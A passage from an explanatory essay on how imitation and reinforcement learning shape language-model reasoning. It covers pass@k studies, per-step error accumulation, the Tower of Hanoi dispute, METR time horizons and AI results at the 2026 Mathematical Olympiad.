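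While R1-Zero gained accuracy by writing more, Meta's Searchformer model learned to take fewer steps than its demonstrator, the A-star search algorithm. In *Beyond A\** (2024), researchers recorded the algorithm as it solved Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Each record listed, in order, the positions that the algorithm added to its search and the ones it removed. A language model learned to continue these records, and so to imitate the search as well as its result. Further fine-tuning then encouraged shorter searches.

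Searchformer found the shortest solution to 93.7% of new puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A-star program that produced its training records. Models trained to predict only the solutions did much worse, even with five to ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. This supports the idea that an imitator can learn more from a demonstrator's reasoning than from its answers, and can then reason in fewer steps.

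The result does not show a lower error rate, because A-star always finds a shortest solution when properly set up, and Searchformer failed to find one in about one in 16 puzzles. Fewer search steps also don't mean less time, since a neural network does far more computation to write down a step than A-star does to take one.

### Does reward teach anything new?

Reward might make a model reliable at what it had already learned by imitation, or teach it to solve problems that were out of reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

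Before training with reward, a model might solve each of five test problems in 30% of its attempts and each of five others in 2%. After training, it might solve each of the first five in 90% of its attempts and never solve the others.

| Attempts allowed | Before reward | After reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

On a single try, the trained model is almost three times as accurate as the original model. With ten tries, the original model does better because it still occasionally solves problems that the trained model no longer solves.

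Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the problems used for training, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, so a little over half of the improvement carried over to new problems. But when each model had 256 attempts per problem, the original solved about 43 more of the 821 test problems than the trained one. Results were similar for larger models, for programming, for problems with pictures, and for six reinforcement learning algorithms.

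The original model and a version trained with reward solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the original solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the original had not.

Given enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts used in this test, would include the right answer about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On the AIME problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning for five out of six problems, excluding a seventh they could not classify. For the trained model, they found one for four out of six.

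One of the solutions that they published as correct shows how generous such a judgment can be. The problem concerns a town of 900 people, who own rings, golf clubs, spades and bags of candy. It gives the number of owners of each (195, 367, 562 and 900), along with the 437 people who own exactly two of the things and the 234 who own exactly three, and asks how many own all four. Calling that number $X$, the original Qwen model correctly wrote that

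$$900=(195+367+562+900)-437-2\times234-3X$$

The model then added wrongly, got a negative number of people, identified this as impossible and tried again. In its final attempt, it gave the sum in brackets as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the total to subtract as 805 instead of 905. The two slips cancelled out, so it reached the right answer, 73. The model had learned a sound method by imitation but carried it out badly. A program that checked only the answer would have rewarded both the method and the slips.

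Yue and colleagues conclude that reward, as developers currently use it, makes a model's existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones. If they are right, their results support the argument that a model can learn a method by imitation and then apply it with fewer errors, though in this case a judge removed the errors. Someone who needs one correct answer and cannot check 256 attempts is much better off with the model trained with reward.

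But a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may have put the right steps together by chance, and training may be what teaches it to do so reliably. The further evidence that the trained model's solutions were already probable for the original model comes from only two AIME problems. The training was also fairly short. It ran for 450 steps, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or about 460,000 attempts in total, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond the original.

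Others report that it can. *ProRL* (2025) claims this for much longer training with reward, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims it for training on a planned progression of problems. The strongest evidence of this kind is a problem that the original model never solves in hundreds of attempts and the trained model solves regularly. Even then, the original model may have been able to solve the problem occasionally, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

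A solution can also be new even if none of its steps are. If a solution takes ten steps and the original model has a one in ten chance of taking each, the chance of the whole solution is one in ten billion, too small for any experiment to find it in the original model. Whether reward has then taught a new ability or combined old ones is partly a question of definition, since even random typing would produce a correct solution in an astronomically large number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge.

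Imitating a stronger model had a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues found that a student model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. In these experiments, imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reward made it reliable within that range.

### Similar gains without reward

If reward only makes good solutions more probable, we should be able to get the same effect by choosing more carefully among the solutions a pretrained model already gives. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They drew complete solutions $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability of giving $x$ and $\alpha$ is a number such as 4. This makes likely solutions much more likely relative to unlikely ones.

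Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which shifts probability toward the likeliest options one word at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in any of six ways, so each complete solution has a probability of 10%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probabilities of the first step alone to the fourth power, so the model chooses A about 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete solutions are raised to the fourth power instead, it chooses B about 98% of the time.

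Real problems have too many possible solutions to list, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program writes part of a solution, goes back to a random point, rewrites the text from there, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. When allowed one answer per problem, the method matched and sometimes beat a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses no further training and no judge, so where it works, the improvement comes from imitation alone.

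Follow-up work reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that raising the power mostly changes a few points in a solution where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, so they concentrated the rewriting there.

The method does not work everywhere, however. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on AIME problems with the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base.

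| Problems | Likeliest word each time | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Searching for probable text did no better overall than always taking the most likely word, which takes far less computation. It also raised the share of solutions without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the search sometimes finds it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the effect of reward to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

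The method depends on the model giving higher probabilities to correct solutions than to wrong ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, describes this as a general tendency, but Wang and colleagues had found that PaLM gave correct and wrong solutions about the same probability after adjusting for length. When they weighted each vote by the solution's full probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% when every vote counted equally.

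Voting can favour the opposite answer to Karan and Du's method. If all six continuations of step A lead to the same answer, that answer gets 60% of the votes, but raising the power nearly eliminates it. Raising the power works when the best route is also the most predictable one, while voting relies on many routes agreeing.

### Is human reasoning a limit or a head start?

Some researchers see the success of reward as a reason to rely less on imitation. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, David Silver and colleagues wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it. The computer scientist Satinder Singh suggested in an accompanying article, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. Silver and Richard Sutton extended the case to AI in general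 in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that systems will have to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world to go beyond what people already know.

This argument is strong for shared errors, because experiments can correct them but voting can't. It is weaker for slips, since the chess programs, which were trained without any reward, outplayed all the people they imitated.

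Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch, because even random moves lead to a finished game with a winner, so the worst player still gets some feedback. Random words, however, almost never produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues argue that there are so many possible texts that a language model starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward, and that pretraining on human text makes successful attempts common enough to learn from. They add that the same pretraining may then confine the search, because attempts that stray far from it are usually nonsense and reward discourages them. They suggest better ways of exploring and repeated interaction with an environment as possible remedies.

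Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, goes further than Silver and Sutton and regards imitation as a hindrance. He imagines a smart person, Alice, with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation. Byrnes expects that she would understand less and learn more slowly than she does now, when she can ask Bob what he means. He agrees that learning to predict what Bob would say is useful, but distinguishes that from repeating it. He expects a future kind of AI that does without imitation to replace language models, much as AlphaGo and its successors replaced earlier Go programs.

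In an online discussion, a critic replied that language models don't simply repeat what they have read. Training on miscellaneous computer code, for example, improves their performance in quite different settings. The critic added that people also learn by imitation, and that Go programs using human games and rules of thumb had come fairly close to human level before AlphaGo.

The history of Go supports the critic more than Byrnes's comparison suggests. AlphaGo began by imitating people and went on to beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero later became stronger without learning from human games, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. R1-Zero, the nearest equivalent among language models, still needed a base model trained on trillions of words of text.

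## Errors per step in long tasks

A small difference in reliability per step matters much more in a long calculation than in a short one. Suppose each step of a task is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is then $p^n$.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
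| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a demonstrator made errors on 1% of steps and its copy on 0.1%, the difference would be small on ten-step problems, where the demonstrator might score 90% and the copy 99%. On 1,000-step problems, the copy would succeed more than a third of the time and the demonstrator almost never.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

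$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps, compared with 693 steps at a 0.1% error rate. On a test made up of single steps, this tenfold gain would appear as an improvement of less than one percentage point.

### Must long answers go wrong?

Language models choose each word based on the words they have already written. In a debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a slide that such models are "doomed". The argument associated with him applies the formula above to every word. If each word has some chance of introducing an error that the model cannot correct, the chance that the answer is right shrinks exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer.

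The usual reply is that a reasoner can check and correct its steps. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of these errors. Its rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. Models can learn to do this. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work during training, and the small models that Ye and colleagues trained on mistakes followed by corrections learned to go back and correct their own.

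Checking at a fixed rate delays failure in long tasks but doesn't prevent it. If 0.1% of steps contain an error that goes uncorrected, about one run in 20,000 will complete 10,000 steps without any. To stay reliable as tasks get longer, a reasoner has to check more thoroughly.

### Drifting away from the demonstrations

LeCun's argument assumes that one error is fatal, which isn't true of many tasks. But an error can make the next one more likely, especially for a copy. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a copy errs in a small share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that its demonstrator meets, its expected number of errors in a task of $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. As with the cloned pilots, one error can take the copy into a situation that no demonstration covered. No example shows how to get back,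 so the copy may keep making errors until the end. There are $T$ chances for the first error and up to $T$ bad steps after it, which is why the bound contains $T^2$.

With an error rate of 0.1%, a copy that always recovered immediately would average 0.1 errors in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. A copy that never recovered would average about 5 errors in 100 steps and 19 in 200, so doubling the length would nearly quadruple its errors.

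Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth can be avoided. Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues ask how many complete demonstrations a copy needs. A longer demonstration has more steps that could go wrong, but also more steps to learn from. If training raises the probability of the whole demonstrated sequence, as it does for language models, these effects can cancel out. The chance that the copy ever departs from its demonstrator during a run then depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the behaviour, but not on the length of the run.

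For a task that either succeeds or fails, the copy's shortfall therefore need not grow with length. If every step is scored separately, the shortfall grows in proportion to length, not to its square. These results assume that the network can represent what the demonstrator does, and that what it must learn does not become more complex as the task gets longer. They limit how much worse the copy can be than its demonstrator, but do not predict that it will be better.

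### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests slips almost in isolation. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the list pairs "apple" with 23 and "river" with −40, the totals after those two words are 23 and −17. The model needs no outside knowledge or planning and only has to repeat a simple step correctly.

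The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

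Larger models completed many more steps before failing than smaller ones, although the smaller models knew everything the task required. This supports the idea that a better imitator makes fewer slips when using a method it already knows. Combining answers from several attempts did not help as much as using a larger model.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning.

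A system trained by imitation might be expected to make more errors once it has made one. In human writing, a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums, so a model that predicts the most likely continuation may get the next one wrong too. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they did not test people on the same task.

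Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which may have taught them to aim for a right answer more than a plausible continuation. They may also have avoided self-conditioning because they worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Models without such training also did better when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which supports this second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

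Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up to 120 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, and GPT-5 up to 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5 made an uncorrected error about once in 10,000 steps.

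Real tasks offer more ways to make mistakes than adding numbers does, and more chances to correct them. This scoring gave no credit for corrections. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, this takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

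*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to compare models that reason at length with standard ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The standard models did as well or better on easy versions of the puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard versions, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, success was common up to five or six disks and then disappeared. The researchers interpreted this collapse in accuracy as a fundamental limit that reasoning only delays.

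But a model that has learned the method and makes occasional slips would also collapse in this way. At an error rate of 1% per move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models have evidently learned the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves before they fail.

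Alex Lawsen raised other objections in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and gave most of the credit for it to the model Claude Opus. He wrote that some solutions were too long for the tested models to write out in full, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. He also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since a solution can be long without being hard to find, and that such a test has to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer.

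These objections weaken the claim that the models could not reason, but the models are still unreliable. A model that has the right method but makes a mistake partway through is no use for a task that needs 1,023 correct moves in a row.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, their system worked as follows:

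1. It started a fresh call to the model, which saw only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model answered with the next move and the position after it.
3. The system threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because confused answers tended to have these faults.
4. It repeated the question until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position on to the next call.

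Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model's error rate on ordinary answers was about one in 1,000. Without voting, it would have had essentially no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 99.9%. If the error rate were 1%, a three-vote lead would give only a 34% chance of finishing without an error, but a four-vote lead would raise it to 99%.

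The vote depends on errors being independent, and these errors nearly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding those answers therefore removed some shared errors that voting might not have corrected.

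The solution took over 3.1 million model calls, with three or more answers per move. Of the proprietary models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although o3-mini made fewer errors. They estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars over the other proprietary models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. The cost rises only a little faster than the number of moves. At a 1% error rate and a 90% chance of success, a task of a million moves needs a lead of four votes, and one of a billion moves needs a lead of five.

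This holds only if each call makes a single move. If a call makes 1,000 moves at a 1% error rate, only about one answer in 23,000 is entirely correct, so a vote among whole answers would rarely include a correct one. Splitting the task also prevents self-conditioning, because no call is given the earlier mistakes.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this approach unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to find one. Each move had one right answer, which the model usually gave, and a short list of disks contained all the information the next call needed. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand, because they knew the right answer to every step. Few real tasks have all these features, and a short conventional program solves the puzzle without errors.

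Still, the experiment is strong evidence that independent slips need not limit the length of a task, provided someone can divide it into small steps with recognizable answers. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, the models also had to divide up the task themselves, and Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as promising.

### How often people fail at long tasks

None of these experiments measured human performance, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did so to express a model's abilities in terms of human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 software tasks, from choosing the right file in a few seconds to research projects lasting many hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them.

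| Tasks | Human attempts | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps taking up to 30 seconds | 249 | 13 (5%) |
| Longer tasks, from one minute to 30 hours | 558 | 272 (49%) |

The attempts took 2,529 hours, almost all of it on the longer tasks, and averaged about four and a half hours each. Skilled people failed nearly half the time on long tasks. METR has played down the human success rates because the participants had little incentive to persist with long tasks, so some of the failures may reflect people giving up rather than making mistakes.

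METR defines the length of a task as the typical time taken by the people who succeeded at it. It then fits a curve to each model's results,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon for each model.

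People do not succeed on 80%, or even 50%, of tasks at every length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, therefore argues for comparing a model with the human success rate on tasks of the same length. It estimated that models would match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, part of the discussion of the essay, the essay's author agreed that horizons calculated this way depend heavily on the quality of the human data.

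### Do failures build up at a steady rate?

The original set of tasks gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple model that predicts a much smaller gap. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success would then decline like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. This is the formula $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. It predicts an 80% horizon of

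$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\times 289\text{ minutes}\approx 93\text{ minutes}$$

Other models also fell short of the prediction, though by less. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change, $e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. The rate is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. He found a $k$ of between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. By February 2026, the best models had reached about the same $\lambda$ as people. With the same $\lambda$, people would succeed less often than models at short tasks and more often at long ones. At a tenth of $\lambda$, a person would succeed 65% of the time and a model with a $k$ of 0.6 would succeed 78% of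 the time. At four times $\lambda$, the person would succeed 19% of the time and the model 10%.

This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has survived. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A $k$ of 0.6 would put it at about 44 minutes, and matching the measured figure would take a $k$ near 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of $k$ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord suspected noise in the data, which is quite possible, since METR (2026) reported that the upper end of the margin of error for the model's 50% horizon on the original tasks was 4.4 times the estimate, or about 21 hours.

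A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without any change in the failure rate within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon is 14 minutes and its 50% horizon is 87 minutes, about six times as long, although its failure rate is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a $k$ below 1 in curves like METR's can never rule out a constant failure rate within tasks, or even a rising one.

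Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, completing a task twice is like completing one task of double the length, so the horizon for succeeding twice should be half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the evidence suggested a rising rate, which drift and self-conditioning would cause. The same evidence could equally mean that tasks become harder for a model faster than they become longer for a person. On METR's later set of tasks, the result depended on whether METR had measured the human times or estimated them.

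Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. This may help explain Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon. If its success rate was close to 80% across that range, a small change in the data could have moved the horizon by many minutes.

They also found, as Zhao reports, that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So failure depends largely on the task, and retrying or taking a vote would correct fewer failures than it did in the Tower of Hanoi.

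Kwa and colleagues' reading of failed runs suggests something similar. Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for only 6 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 7 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 runs, compared with 2 for o1. Part of the progress was therefore better recovery from mistakes, as the reply to LeCun would predict. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, but the tasks it failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

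### Longer horizons and less certain measurements

Horizons have since grown beyond what METR can measure well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times are also less certain at these lengths, because METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January 2026 set.

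In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to say what a correct step would be in tasks like these, so neither a vote nor an automatic check is easy to apply.

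The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate how long models can work unaided. He bases this on OpenAI's and Google's data about their own use of AI. He writes that the length of task AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

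## Mathematics contests and reasoning tests with human scores

METR's paid professionals had little incentive to keep working on a long task. Contestants at an international olympiad have trained for years and want to win, so their scores are a better guide to what people can do. By 2026, AI systems had matched or beaten the best contestants in mathematics and programming, though it is less clear whether they did so by making fewer slips.

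### Full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20. Contestants write proofs for six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, and each proof earns up to 7 points. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that 666 people took part in Shanghai in July 2026 and seven got the full 42 points. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, gives the median score as 16. The gold medal cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

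Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (called RedNote in English), said their systems had also scored 42. Companies received the problems only after the contestants finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that nobody helped its model and that IMO organisers graded the proofs. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how the model wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps and revised them. The model could also run Python code, while the contestants had no computers.

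There is little official confirmation of the two perfect scores. AFP attributes them to the companies, and the IMO (2026) congratulated the contestants in its closing notice without mentioning AI. In 2025, by contrast, Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its score of 35, as Dawn (2025) reported. OpenAI claimed the same score that year, but former medallists had graded its proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader at that contest objects even to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few individual graders is very different from grading through channels that all the officials endorse. NVIDIA reports a much weaker result from official grading in 2026, discussed below, so some AI entries were officially graded that year. This makes Xiaohongshu's claim plausible, and the company has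 published a proof that mathematicians can check.

Even if both claims are right, a perfect score on six problems is weak evidence of a low error rate. If failures were independent, a system that failed one problem in ten would get a perfect score 53% of the time, and one that failed a quarter of all problems would get one 18% of the time.

It is also weak evidence about slips, because contestants lose few points through them. The British team lost 89 points, and the Chinese team, whose scores appear in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, lost 20. The twelve contestants scored below the full 7 points on 19 solutions. Only one of these scored 6, the kind of mark a good proof with a small mistake would earn. The other 18 scored 4 or less, mostly 0 or 1. Some of these contestants may have been misled by an early slip, but most probably never found the idea they needed. Full marks mainly show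 that a machine can find such ideas.

The models approached some problems differently from the way people usually do. Problem 3 in 2026 was a game in which two players cut up pieces of wood. A gold medallist from China's national olympiad said that people usually turn it into a question about connections in a graph, while Xiaohongshu's model used a proof by induction. But in 2025, Epoch AI found that the models' solutions to Problem 5 followed the straightforward approach that people take. On Problem 6, which Epoch AI rated very hard, the models did not reach the right final answer.

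The rise from 35 points in 2025 to 42 in 2026 doesn't reliably measure progress either, since the same IMO grader warns that the exam's content varies greatly from year to year. The gain in speed is clearer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Google's account of its 2024 entry, which solved four problems after people had translated them into formal language, taking up to three days on some of them. The 2025 entry worked from the original problems and finished within the contestants' time limit.

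### How one system earned its gold medal

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's 2026 entry in enough detail to show where its reliability came from. The entry had no access to the internet, code or a formal proof checker. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points. Its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 earned a single point apiece, and the other four earned full marks. Kevin Wai, one of the British gold medallists, had the same result except for one point fewer on Problem 3.

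Wai wrote one set of solutions. The NVIDIA system worked on each problem in up to eight rounds:

1. Three versions of one language model wrote 384 proofs between them, following eight prompts that suggested different strategies.
2. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments called it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passed, the models revised up to 16 of the best ones, using the judges' criticisms, to produce another 192 proofs.
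4. At the end, all three versions scored the remaining finalists, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

The system finished the four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, long before the contestants' deadline. But to find all six of the proofs it submitted, it used 1,464 hours of processor time and generated about 707 million tokens, enough text for some 5,000 novels. Because it selected its proofs carefully from hundreds of attempts, its error rate is lower than that of a single attempt.

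The judges shared some errors. Moshkov and colleagues later examined 300 proofs from a practice run on 30 other problems, using a jury of three models from other companies to decide which were right. Of the two judging models, one accepted 12.4% of the wrong proofs and the other accepted 4.5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 0.6% of the wrong proofs. Both accepted 1.1%, which was two proofs, so their errors were close to independent, as far as such a small number can show. One of these proofs had a minor flaw. The other relied on a symmetry that did not exist, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions of the model had given it full marks in all 24 judgments, so no vote among those judges could have caught the error.

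The two judges were so strict that they also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. The researchers accepted this because a rejected proof can still come back in a later round, while a wrong proof that passes ends the search.

In the contest itself, the judges and the jury of outside models both estimated that the system had earned about 32 points. The two missing points were on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. Nothing in the system could have revealed this blind spot before people graded the proofs.

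More attempts by the same model also brought little improvement. On the practice problems, the version trained with reward earned 135 of 210 points with 128 attempts per problem, and doubling the attempts raised this to 139. Adding 64 attempts by a version trained on another model's solutions to the original 128 instead raised the score to 159, using about the same amount of compute. Each version repeatedly failed on some problems that the other could solve.

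### Programming contests and visual puzzles

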